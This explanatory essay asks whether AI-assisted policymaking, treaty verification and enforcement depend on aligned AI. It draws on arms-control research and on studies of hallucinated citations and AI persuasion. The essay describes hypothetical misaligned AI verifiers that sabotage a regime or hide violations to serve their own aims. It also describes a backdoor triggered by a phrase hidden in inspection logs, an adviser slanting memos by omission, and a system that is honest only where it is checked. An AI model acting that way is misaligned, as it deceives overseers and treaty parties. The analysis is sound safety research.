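# How far AI-assisted policymaking, treaty verification and enforcement depend on trustworthy AI

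## What is the claim, and what would make an AI trustworthy?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the technical aim of making AI systems have the goals their legitimate overseers intend, and keep to them when nobody is watching. Many researchers expect AI systems to match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and their plans for this differ in how much they rely on governance and how much on alignment.

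An alignment-first plan relies mainly on developers learning to build powerful systems that reliably do what their overseers intend. Other problems, such as a careless competitor, then become easier because safe systems can help with them. A governance-first plan relies mainly on laws, treaties and enforcement, and does not assume that anyone will solve alignment in time. The rules are meant to limit the danger until the technical work catches up or turns out to have been easy. The clearest examples are proposals to halt development. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until developers can pursue it safely. A coalition of states would use its control over advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing to deter and detect violators.

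Most people who think about developing advanced AI safely mix "safety progress" and "capability restraint". Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts these as separate factors, along with risk evaluation, and he has written about all three.

The dependence claim is that governance-first plans work only if the AI systems governments use to govern are trustworthy. If that is right, these plans are not really an alternative to plans that rely on aligning AI. A state that chose treaties because it doubted anyone could align AI would still need aligned AI to run them.

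### The argument in steps

Governing a technology involves separate jobs, or governance functions, such as drafting a rule, inspecting a site, judging whether something was a breach, and cutting off a violator. The dependence claim concerns three groups of these functions. Policy analysis is working out what the rules should be and what would follow from them. Verification, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) define it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consists of processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement consists of the steps that stop, punish or reverse a breach once somebody has found it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also separates verification from enforcement at the discovery of a breach, and leaves the choice of responses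 for separate research.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs:

1. A governance-first plan succeeds only if policy analysis, verification and enforcement work.
2. At the scale and speed of advanced AI, they work only with AI labour.
3. The AI that supplies this labour must be trustworthy.
4. Trustworthy means aligned.

So the plan succeeds only if aligned AI is already available, though it was meant to work without it. Each step states a necessary condition for the one before it, so a critic needs to refute only one step. The argument also depends heavily on how people read "only with" in premise 2, which could mean anything from "much faster with" to "impossible without".

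Hardly anyone who writes about AI treaties disputes premise 1 as it applies to verification. The preamble of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recognises that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify every party's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that timely enforcement is impossible without verification, and that states might cooperate only if they can check on one another. Scher and Thiergart explain that some states may see a strategic benefit in cheating, so a treaty that rests on goodwill invites defection.

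Premise 2 has less direct support, and most of it comes from expectations about speed. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith expects large amounts of fast, high-quality AI labour to accelerate progress in AI capabilities massively, and he worries about what follows if safety work gets no comparable help. The essay extends the point beyond laboratory research to forecasting, risk evaluation and capability restraint. He limits the worry to relatively hard versions of the safety problem and to cases without large amounts of capability restraint. A governance-first plan aims to provide that restraint, so a defender can reply that the plan would itself slow the progress it has to keep ahead of.

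Scher and Thiergart give a figure that illustrates premise 2. Security planners currently assume that the most dangerous state hacking operation would involve roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that once AI systems perform like human experts, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AIs. An inspectorate staffed only by people would have trouble keeping up with a cheat on that scale. The figure is not a forecast, and because it concerns attacks on a verification system, it doesn't directly measure how much AI the inspectors would need.

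The literature is fairly explicit about premise 3, at least for verification. Scher and Thiergart write that the viability of AI-enabled methods depends on whether developers can make the systems "competent, trustworthy, and robust to adversaries". They also warn that a misaligned AI that states deploy to secure a verification regime may sabotage the regime if doing so serves the AI's own goals.

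Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, reaches a similar conclusion about enforcement. His scenario involves a leading AI company and a hypothetical international agency that tracks AI projects and can censure or shut down dangerous ones. The agency starts monitoring companies before any AI is both aligned and powerful enough to transform the world. The company and the agency deploy such systems to restrain other actors only in a later phase, once there are grounds for confidence in them. Karnofsky allows one exception. If others were about to release something worse, it might be right, as a true last resort, to accept a real risk that the restraining AI was itself catastrophically misaligned.

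He also writes in his essay that he dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem, because he expects a series of alignment problems for systems of different ability, and thinks some systems could be very easy to align but not very powerful. The conclusion is therefore ambiguous about how capable the aligned system must be. Needing an aligned system that can sort inspection records is a much smaller assumption than needing an aligned superintelligence.

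### Who makes the argument?

Few sources explicitly state the whole argument, with all four premises and the conclusion. Most of what exists is scattered remarks that each cover two or three steps.

The researcher Carl Shulman came closest to stating the claim in full in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast. He was discussing how much honest AI advisers could help governments, not criticizing governance-first plans. He thought they could help a great deal, and went through the COVID-19 pandemic from early detection to vaccine trials, pointing out where credible forecasts would have changed decisions. But he called the ability of different parties to trust that the AI really is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". However sophisticated the technology, the parties, or people they trust, would have to be able to verify for themselves that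 the system was doing what its makers claimed.

In his example, someone deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI consults ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's own product, and it recommends a regulation very favourable to OpenAI. The advice might be correct, but the person has no good way to tell.

Later in the interview Shulman comes closer to the complete argument, this time about enforcement inside a country. If machines largely replace soldiers and police, protecting a democratic constitution depends on the loyalties of those machines, which would have to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He therefore wants the problems of AI alignment and honest AI advice solved, and he wants institutional procedures to ensure that the motives people put into the machines reflect many factions and interests. Together these points are something like premises 2 to 4 for one governance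 function. Although Shulman accepts much of the dependence, he does not conclude that governance must wait for alignment. He says the best situation might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time when AI fully automates AI research, and he is more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers than to a voluntary pause.

### Four properties in one word

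Premise 4 has some basis in how specialists talk. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart, following earlier work, list four arguments that a developer might include in one. The system may be too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability). Safeguards may prevent it from causing one (control). It may behave well even though it could do otherwise (trustworthiness). Or AI advisers that are already trustworthy may vouch for it (deference). Trustworthiness in this sense is very nearly the same as alignment.

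A treaty inspector needs more than that from an AI system. Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and an AI system reads the logs and camera footage from each side's data centres and reports violations. To be trustworthy, that system needs at least four properties, and the inspection can fail if it lacks any one of them.

| Property | What it means | How the inspection fails without it |
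|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system gets the answer right | It mistakes a training run that the operator has slowed down as a disguise for permitted use |
| Alignment | It pursues the aims its overseers intend, watched or not | It recognises the forbidden run and reports nothing, because the run serves its own aims |
| Freedom from tampering | Nobody has altered the system, its software or its inputs | A phrase that the host state hid in the logs sets off a backdoor, and the system reports full compliance |
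| Impartiality | It does not favour one party over another | It flags every doubtful case in the rival's data centres and lets its builder's doubtful cases pass |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model or its software, to be activated by a chosen trigger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says a backdoor can be in the model itself, which behaves normally until it receives a particular input, or in the ordinary programs that run the model and connect it to its tools.

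Once these properties are distinguished, premise 4 is false as worded. An aligned system can be inaccurate, since having the right aims does not make it good at reading chip logs. An attacker can also compromise it. A password trained into the model is an arguable example, because such a model perhaps never had quite the right aims. But an attacker who forges the camera feed, or rewrites the report on its way out, ruins the inspection without changing the model's aims.

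Impartiality is the most awkward of the four, because the definition of alignment refers to "legitimate overseers" and a treaty has at least two sets of them. A system that State A built and that serves its officials' intentions exactly is aligned from State A's point of view but useless to State B. Defining a treaty inspector's overseers as all the parties jointly would make impartiality part of alignment, but somebody would still have to write instructions that both sides accept and show each side that the system follows them. Shulman considers this a difficult problem at present.

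The argument still works with a weaker premise, that a system must be aligned to be trustworthy but alignment alone is not enough. Governance-first plans therefore still depend on alignment. If anything, they depend on more, because a trustworthy system must also be accurate, free from tampering and impartial. These require testing, security work and negotiation respectively, and a breakthrough in alignment would not deliver any of them by itself. The weaker premise may not hold for every job, though. Shulman thinks a weaker party's models might get real help from cross-examining a more capable model that nobody trusts.

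An AI can also be trustworthy without being trusted. The linchpin in Shulman's remark is the parties' ability to trust, and a government could reasonably refuse to rely on a system that had all four properties if it could not confirm them. That refusal would damage a treaty as much as a real defect in the system would.

### Three degrees of dependence

Premise 2 runs together three situations that put very different demands on the AI.

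In the mildest version of the claim, people can do the job adequately and AI makes it cheaper or faster. Scher and Thiergart suggest that drones could follow shipments of AI chips in addition to standard security measures. If the drones failed, those measures would remain. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to be critical if states need verification soon. An untrustworthy AI that assists with such a job wastes time and may mislead people, but they know the job and have some chance of noticing.

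Dependence on AI is stronger when the job can't be done to an acceptable standard without it. Scher and Thiergart describe an "evaluations bot" that rival states would build jointly. Testing a model properly may require repeated experiments with direct access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Human inspectors have the skill to do this, but a state may be unwilling to give foreign inspectors that access. The bot would run the experiments instead and release only a non-sensitive result. If the bot is untrustworthy, this part of the verification fails, and its work is difficult to check because it was built so that inspectors would not need to see the evidence. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that models capable enough for some of these tasks may not be trustworthy.

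Dependence on trustworthy AI is strongest when AI makes the final decision and that decision takes effect before any person reviews it. *Treaty-Following AI* comes close to this case. It proposes AI agents that carry out their state's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty, and it calls the resulting commitments "self-executing". When such an agent refuses an order, its own reading of the treaty settles the matter for the moment, although the article also considers special courts or arbitrators for questions of interpretation. The agent needs the relevant properties before deployment, because a later correction may come after the harm.

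States can arrange the same task so that it depends on AI to any of the three degrees. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose using trusted AI models to search camera footage from data centres for violations. With a dozen sites, a few shifts of inspectors could watch the screens themselves and use software to save time. If the treaty has to cover thousands of small sites, because developers have learned to spread one training run across many of them, nobody will watch most of the footage unless the AI flags it. If the treaty also lets the AI switch off a site's chips as soon as it detects a violation, inspectors will learn about the decision only afterwards.

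## Can governments use AI for policy advice they cannot fully check?

Governments made policy for centuries without AI, but officials have started handing the work over to it, so a governance-first plan may depend on AI for policymaking more than it seems to. US federal agencies have for years used AI to translate documents, analyse data and categorise public comments, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

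Officials making policy gather evidence, summarise what the public told them, draft text, forecast what a rule would do, recommend an option, and decide. An AI system can get any of these steps wrong or slant them, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. Somebody will probably catch a made-up reference but miss an omission from a recommendation.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes write plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. If the statement cites a published article, anyone can check it by looking for the article. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes several cases in which people outside government did so. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) and a Croatian news report, 24sata's *Nova sramota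 Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, add details on who checked.

| Document | What was wrong | Who checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 academic references did not exist | The news site News24; journal editors confirmed it | ABP Live |
| A 2025 threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect | Researchers at a German public institution | iAfrica |
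| The White House's 2025 report on children's health | Several studies did not exist, and at least 21 of 522 footnotes had dead links | The Washington Post | HealthDay |
| US health department grant notices, 2026 | Of 7 articles, 2 appeared to be invented and 3 were not in the journals named | An expert witness in a lawsuit | 24sata |

Two reports that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for governments contained faulty citations. Academics alleged that its report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contained fake references and fabricated quotations. Deloitte confirmed in September 2025 that generative AI tools had produced wrong citations, published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. Its 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also cited studies that did not exist. Paoli (2025) notes in *Deloitte allegedly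 cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the fake studies carried the names of real researchers, so a reviewer who recognised the names would have been reassured.

Outsiders found all of these errors after publication. In the US grants case, local governments and health groups had a strong motive to look because they stood to lose money under new rules for teenage pregnancy prevention. American law requires agencies to give reasons for such rules. Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the rules on 19 August 2026 while the lawsuit continues. He called the references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though 24sata points out that he did not find that the department had used AI. By then the department had terminated grants worth about $67 million, and Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* reports that the judge did not restore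 them.

Spot checks would not have been enough to rule out fake references in South Africa's draft, which was meant to set up the country's AI commission, ethics board and regulator. An official who looked up ten of its 67 references at random would have had a little over a one-in-three chance of missing all six known fakes. Looking up all 67 is tedious but well within a ministry's means.

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated roughly one in five of its citations and did worse on specialised or obscure topics. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. Weaker performance on specialised topics would still be a problem for AI governance, because few officials know the field's literature well enough to suspect that a reference is false.

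None of this requires aligned AI, because a clerk can find out whether a reference exists. But the check can't reveal a real study that the AI found and left out because it supported the opposite conclusion.

### Summaries and drafts

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult to analyse public consultations, in which a government asks people to comment on a proposal. According to *Consult*, a description from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the software first classifies each written answer by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then generates topics, merges similar ones, rewords any that take a side, and matches the answers to the resulting list of neutral topics.

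*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew around 2,000 responses. Consult's agreement with expert reviewers, measured by the F1 score, was 0.76 out of 1. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accept, and recall (R), the share of the correct labels that the tool finds, using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If both were 0.76, reviewers would reject about one in four of the tool's labels, and the tool would miss about one in four of the correct labels.

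People disagree about such labels too. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 when the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry, used it on its call for views. Human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. In the Scottish trial, the tool and the experts ranked the themes almost identically, and a minister is likely to look at that ranking.

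However, an F1 score is a poor measure of whether a tool's errors are slanted against particular views. Two tools that each misplace 100 of 2,000 answers could have about the same score but affect the ranking of themes very differently. If the errors fall evenly across twenty themes, each theme loses about five answers and the ranking hardly changes. If all 100 come from one theme that 150 people raised, such as objections from small firms, that theme falls towards the bottom of the list.

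The UK government promises that officials will always review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds. That is probably long enough to judge whether a theme fits the response on the screen, but noticing that a theme is missing from the list would require reading many of the raw responses.

A blind comparison is better for finding slant. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, compared a similar tool's output with datasets that people had already analysed. They also ran a live pilot in which reviewers saw the tool's analysis first and amended it. Reviewers who start from the tool's labels may let a doubtful one stand, which raises measured agreement. A government can avoid this by having people who haven't seen the output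 label a random sample of answers. It has little need to trust the tool, because it keeps the raw responses and can recount them at any time.

Drafting is harder to check, because a legal text can be fluent and still conflict with a statute that the reader has forgotten. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that producing a draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and that he wanted a rule to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter had said that the model would do 80% to 90% of the work and staff would do the rest. One employee took this to mean that the job would become proofreading.

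One attendee recalled that the sample document at that demonstration appeared to lack the text that goes into the federal code. Any rule writer would notice that, but a gas pipeline safety margin set slightly too low would be harder to spot. The department also has fewer people who might catch such an error, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. White House reviewers, public commenters or the courts might catch an error that the drafters miss, but after them only an accident would reveal it. One staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

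The department is choosing to depend on AI, since it wrote such rules for decades without it. But if the experienced rule writers leave because the software is there, the choice will be hard to reverse.

### The case for honest advisers

Carl Shulman hopes AI advisers will do much more than speed up paperwork, and in his 80,000 Hours interview he uses COVID-19 as an example. He argues that the pandemic did more than $10 trillion in damage, so spending $100 billion the year before to prevent it would have been worthwhile, and an AI adviser could have made that clear beforehand. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play the news down. With an honest AI's advice on record, they could have reported the danger and pointed to that advice if anyone complained.

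He makes a similar point about Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished. Politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that then failed. If everybody knew that a credible adviser had recommended a much bigger purchase, the political risk would lie in ignoring that advice.

Much of the benefit here is political, because the AI adviser makes it politically safer for a policymaker to make the sensible choice. This only works if people believe the adviser, and if they were wrong to believe it, a bad decision would become safer for the policymaker in the same way.

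People can use forecasts to test whether an AI adviser deserves to be believed, because the outcomes eventually become known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over several hundred forecasts, an adviser that consistently skews its probabilities towards what its maker would like will score worse than one that doesn't.

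Shulman said in 2024 that early attempts to forecast with language models were "not very good at it yet". He also identified a problem that better models don't solve. A developer can train and test a system on what happens to a million individual workers next year, because their outcomes are largely independent of one another, but there is only one history of recessions, wars and new technologies. A model that learns from the 2008 recession also learns something about unemployment in 2009, so the developer has far fewer separate tests than questions.

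Advice on an unrepeatable choice is even harder to score. To recommend licensing large AI training runs, an adviser has to compare what would happen with licences and without them. The government will see only one of these outcomes. If it adopts licences and no disaster follows, the licences may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. A good record on ordinary forecasts is some evidence that the adviser is competent, but weaker evidence that it is honest, because a misaligned system could forecast truthfully in the many cases that people will check and mislead them in the one that matters to its goals.

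### Would independent advisers agree?

For questions that events don't settle, Shulman proposes checking whether AI systems trained by different groups agree. Political parties, countries and religious groups would each train a system to predict the world accurately, then use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, to read out what the system represents as true. If the method works, he expects the systems to give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. People who can't follow the technical work could still take the agreement as a sign that the answers are true. He acknowledges that others will build deceptive systems and claim to have followed the method, and that bystanders may be unable to tell the difference.

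Existing models give different advice on questions of this kind. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, tested eight models from US and Chinese developers on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. The team varied the wording and the state being advised, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly.

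The arms-control scenarios are more relevant to a governance-first plan because they concern whether a state should cooperate with an agreement that limits weapons. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favoured cooperating in 59% and 56% of answers. Two foreign ministries that relied on different models could therefore get different advice about the same treaty, and neither would know this from reading its own model's advice.

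The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official can expose this sort of error fairly easily by asking again, but repetition does not expose a consistent bias. Gemini, the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

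The advice also varied with the state receiving it. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use. Their benchmark has no correct answers and no human baseline. An official trying to tell whether advice is slanted faces the same problem, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

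Nobody trained the eight models in the way Shulman proposes, so these results do not refute him. They do show that agreement between models can be ambiguous. Every model answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons. The evidence may be that clear, or all the developers may have trained their models to avoid endorsing such weapons, in which case eight matching answers provide little more evidence than one.

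*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes another habit that models shared, this time in a simulation where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders through 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, they chose from a list of actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 329 turns, no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed their behaviour considerably. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. A test without a deadline would not have predicted well how either model behaved under one. The models were also playing to win a game, and might behave differently when advising a government.

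Older experiments had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in wargames between invented countries escalated unpredictably. Lamparth and colleagues found in the same year that models in a US–China wargame could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues, who summarise both studies, also describe an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

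### Advice that persuades

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government could adopt the same principle for AI policy. But the person who decides has usually read or discussed the AI's advice first, and AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.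 Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

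Officials may respond differently from survey participants, and the experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade, which a ministry would presumably not do. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This is reassuring about distant elections, but less so about a minister who reads a brief and signs a decision the same day.

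A ministry could use the experimenters' remedy and cap the length of AI advice so that staff could check every claim. But a shorter memo also gives the AI more reason to leave things out.

### The missing option

Suppose a ministry wants to license large uses of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI, and the calculations done on them). It asks an AI adviser for a memo on the options. The company that built the adviser also rents out data centres.

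The memo compares three schemes: developers could report large training runs afterwards, apply for a licence before each run, or hold a company-wide licence and submit to yearly inspections. It describes each scheme fairly, with real references and reasonable cost estimates. But it omits a fourth scheme that would cost the AI adviser's maker money, which is to license data centres and require them to turn away any customer without a permit.

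The omission might come from a hidden loyalty, but it might equally come from a gap in the training data or from an official who asked about "licensing developers" without thinking about the wording. The memo would look the same in each case. Checking the references would not reveal the omission, and the forecasts for the three listed schemes may be good. Running the adviser again could produce the same three. Checking the consultation is more likely to help, because if some respondents had proposed licensing data centres, a blind recount of the responses would find a theme with no matching option in the memo.

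Otherwise the reviewer needs something to compare the memo with. The simplest aid is a list of options that the reviewer writes before opening the memo. To write it, the reviewer needs enough knowledge of the industry to realise that data centres can control who uses their chips, and enough time to think. It would also help to see the adviser's instructions and the sources it consulted, especially sources it read but didn't use.

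A second and third adviser from unrelated companies could also help, but only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If each would independently miss the fourth option 30% of the time, all three would miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³). If they miss it for the same reason, because all three makers own data centres or because the option is rare in the text they all learned from, the figure stays near 30%.

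The nuclear benchmark contains a small real example of a missing option. Human experts wrote its arms-control questions with two possible answers, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, which the experts' list had left out. An official can do something similar by asking an adviser to criticise a list of options that somebody else drew up. This works less well on the adviser's own list, particularly if the adviser left an option out deliberately.

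The ministry could also test the adviser in advance by giving it the papers from old decisions for which the full range of options is already known. Officials could then count the options it leaves out and check whether the omissions tend to favour the adviser's maker. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests a related test for journalism that misleads by combining true statements, in which researchers measure what readers come to believe about questions whose answers are known. Officials could similarly read the memo and then answer factual questions about who controls access to large clusters of chips. If they come away thinking that only developers do, the memo has misled them even though every sentence in it is true.

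Publishing the memo is probably the strongest check, since someone who would gain from the fourth scheme is likely to read it and complain. Journalists and plaintiffs caught the invented references in much the same way. Treaty negotiators often work in secret and against a deadline, so they would have to rely on whatever options they had listed themselves.

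## What could AI add to the verification of weapons treaties?

States have verified treaties on nuclear weapons since the 1970s and on chemical weapons since the 1990s, mostly without AI. Verification is a series of steps, from a state declaring what it owns to other states responding if the declaration proves false. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, could help much more at some steps than at others.

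| Step | What happens | Uses and proposals for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A state lists its weapons, materials or facilities | Finding gaps and figures that contradict one another |
| Data collection | Satellites, cameras and sensors record activity | Combining images, trade records and publications in many languages |
| Detection of anomalies | Someone notices activity that the declaration doesn't explain | Scanning satellite images, camera footage and seismic signals |
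| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and take samples | Planning visits and analysing samples |
| Finding of breach | A treaty body or the member states judge the evidence | Very few; most experts want people to decide |
| Political response | States negotiate, impose sanctions or do nothing | Almost none |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras in nuclear plants to help check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A camera above a pond of spent fuel may take pictures for months, nearly all of them showing a still pond. Inspectors have to find the few in which a crane lifts out a container, then check whether the operator declared the movement. The agency has worked on machine learning that picks out those pictures. Inspectors can measure what the software misses by reviewing every picture in a sample of the footage themselves.

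The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but it already has a network of about 300 monitoring stations that pick up vibrations, underwater and low-frequency sound, and traces of radioactivity. Software groups the signals into likely events, and human analysts correct the list. Researchers have built machine-learning versions of this software, which they can train on plenty of earthquakes but very few nuclear tests. Under the treaty, member states judge whether an event was a test.

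Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing states both declare their trade in certain chemicals. Their figures often differ for harmless reasons, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. Officials can use software to match the records and account for many of these differences, which leaves fewer to ask about.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, relied on inspectors as well as satellites. The Federation of American Scientists says inspectors could count the deployed missiles or bombers at a base and check how many warheads one of them carried. Russia stopped complying with the verification rules in 2023, citing the conflict in Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026).

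The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not respond before the deadline.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed an interim agreement that satellites could verify. Each side would make its forces easier for the other to see by opening silo doors as a satellite passed over and putting unique markings on mobile launchers and bombers. Optical and radar satellites would take the pictures, and AI would help detect, classify and count the bombers.

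The proposal has a precedent in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. Both sides observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections. Satellites have improved greatly since then, and Morić and Korda think a state could hardly hide the construction of a large silo field today. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers using open sources found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021.

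Counting warheads is harder because they sit inside the missile. One solution is a counting rule, like New START's, which counted every bomber as one warhead whatever it carried. Another is to expose the tops of missiles while a satellite passes. Decoys and real warheads would look the same in the satellite's picture, but decoys can only make the count too high, so the picture would still set an upper limit on that missile's warheads at that moment.

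Between such displays, a state could add warheads to missiles it already has. Morić and Korda warn that without limits the two countries could load hundreds more this way, and might double their deployed warheads within a few years. A better image classifier would not detect the added warheads, because nothing in the image would change.

The plan also depends on each side not interfering with the other's satellites. Before New START expired, Gleason and Riesbeck pointed out in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* that the treaty's formal ban on interfering with verification satellites would lapse too. A new agreement could restore the ban, but the two sides would have to negotiate it, and the Federation of American Scientists says funding cuts have reduced the US government's capacity to carry out a follow-on agreement.

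AI has a fairly small part in this plan. Analysts in the SALT II years kept track of about 2,000 launchers a side without modern AI, and New START capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers. AI would let analysts check more images more often. If it miscounted the bombers at an air base, an analyst could open the image and count them again, so the two governments would not need to trust it very much.

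### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical post on the arms-control blog The Trench, notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan.

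Russia reacted warmly. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested that states write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*

The convention has no verification regime in which such a system could be used. Negotiators spent seven years on one before the United States rejected it in 2001. Verification is difficult partly because thousands of institutions do relevant research, companies guard their methods, and a laboratory can remove evidence quickly. The convention's basic rule is also hard to verify. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the convention prohibits everything relevant to it unless held for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

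It is therefore legal to grow bacteria in a fermenter for a vaccine, but a violation to grow the same bacteria in the same fermenter for a weapon. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, defends the definition on the grounds that it will still apply to technologies nobody has invented yet. It also attributes the lack of a verification mechanism to the difficulty of proving malicious intent. The other side can learn most of what it wants to know from an accurate count of missile silos, because a silo has only one plausible use, but an accurate count of fermenters wouldn't show whether any were being used to make weapons.

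Most of the experts who responded to Trump welcomed his attention to the issue more than the technology. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for a UN committee, Lentzos (2025) said that AI could "augment, but not replace" the human and institutional foundations of trust, and that states should decide what a verification mechanism is for before designing tools for it. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) wrote that nobody sees a way for AI alone to fill the verification gap. He urged diplomats to worry less about the technical details and to make use of the interest from a government that had long resisted verification.

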